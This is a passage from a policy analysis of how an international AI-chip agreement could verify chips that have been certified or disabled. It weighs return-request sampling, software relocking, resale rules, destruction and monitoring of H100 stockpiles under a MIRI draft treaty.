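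Visiting sites would therefore be a poor way to check scattered chips. If the owner had spread the batch over 6,250 sites of 16 chips, inspecting them at the CFE's permanent rate of 15 percent a year would take about 940 visits a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose return requests, which would avoid these visits. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the holders would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. Under an agreement, the chips could go to the embassy of any inspecting country for a performance test. If 1 percent of the batch had been restored, a yearly sample of 299 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including a restored one, however widely the batch was scattered.

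Some holders will be unable to produce a chip for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia data-center chips each year, which for this batch would mean about 450 replacements annually. An owner could also falsely claim that a missing chip had failed. Holders should have to keep a failed chip until somebody certifies its destruction, as the MIRI draft already requires for covered chips. A chip that nobody can produce should count as restored.

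The other problem, a serious one, is that a holder that had switched the links back on with software could switch them off again before calling the courier, and the test would find nothing. A program could relock thousands of chips in minutes, far faster than mechanics could strip new wiring out of a few aircraft. Later checks are therefore worth much less if software can reverse the change. A counter inside the chip that recorded every firmware change and could not run backward would help, although the holder would have years to attack it.

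### Known facilities or free resale

Keeping certified chips in known facilities would make return requests easier to enforce and let inspectors arrive without warning. But an owner that had to keep its chips in listed buildings and admit inspectors might see little benefit in certification. If owners could resell certified chips freely, the chips would have their full market value, but within a few years nobody would know where most of them were.

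A compromise would be to keep the batch in known facilities for the first two years and then allow sales to registered buyers in member countries. The two years would give other governments time to discover a flaw in the alteration while they could still find the chips. After that, the seller would update the register at each sale, and every buyer would have to agree to return chips on request. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval before covered chips move. Requiring approval for each sale of certified chips would be excessive, but requiring notice is reasonable for large lots.

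### When a check finds a restored chip

The CFE Treaty had no procedure for counting a trainer aircraft again after it was rearmed. An agreement on AI chips would need such a procedure for chips whose capabilities are restored after certification, and it would have to distinguish a hobbyist's experiment from a government's plan to restore them.

Finding one restored chip in a sample of 299 does not show whether the case is isolated, because the result is statistically consistent with up to about 1.6 percent of the batch, or some 1,600 chips, being restored. That chip should therefore come back under the agreement, and inspectors should draw a second sample of 2,995. If that sample is clean, the upper estimate falls to roughly 140 chips and the certification can stand. If it contains another restored chip, the whole batch would come back under the agreement, and the owner's government would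 have to return it to monitored facilities. The government probably could not do that if the chips had already gone to thousands of buyers, which is another argument for the two-year wait.

Before certification is complete, the CFE rule works better, with an objection keeping every chip in the batch under the agreement. Requiring reasons for an objection would not remove the veto. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each overrule the technical body, so either could hold up a batch for as long as it wanted.

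### Destroying or storing the chips instead

Destruction needs no later checks, no register of buyers and no assumption about what software can undo. Inspectors would still have to power up a sample of at least 299 chips before shredding began, because an owner could shred replicas and keep the real chips. Destruction would cost $3 billion at the 2025 price, and less for older chips.

Permanent monitoring has a stronger case because it preserves most of the chips' value. Where inspectors could not verify how chips were used, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues consider this the only feasible option short of destroying existing stockpiles, because current chips have so little security. Chips in known places are also easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement.

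The main reply is that a country might leave the agreement. Monitored chips keep their full capability, so a government that expelled the inspectors would have 100,000 working H100s. By the draft's figures, those chips could do enough computation within hours to cross its threshold for banned training, if they worked together perfectly. A batch with its links permanently disabled would be much less useful to that government. Certification would also suit owners that will not accept foreign monitoring.

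This reply holds only if the change is permanent. If the government could unlock certified chips with a software update, it would have nearly the same stockpile as under monitoring, but other countries would have no inspectors there to notice. For H100s already in use, no available change is known to be both permanent and easy to confirm, so monitoring is the safer choice, with destruction as the fallback if owners refuse monitoring. Certification makes more sense for new chips that a manufacturer builds without the links or with part of the memory missing.
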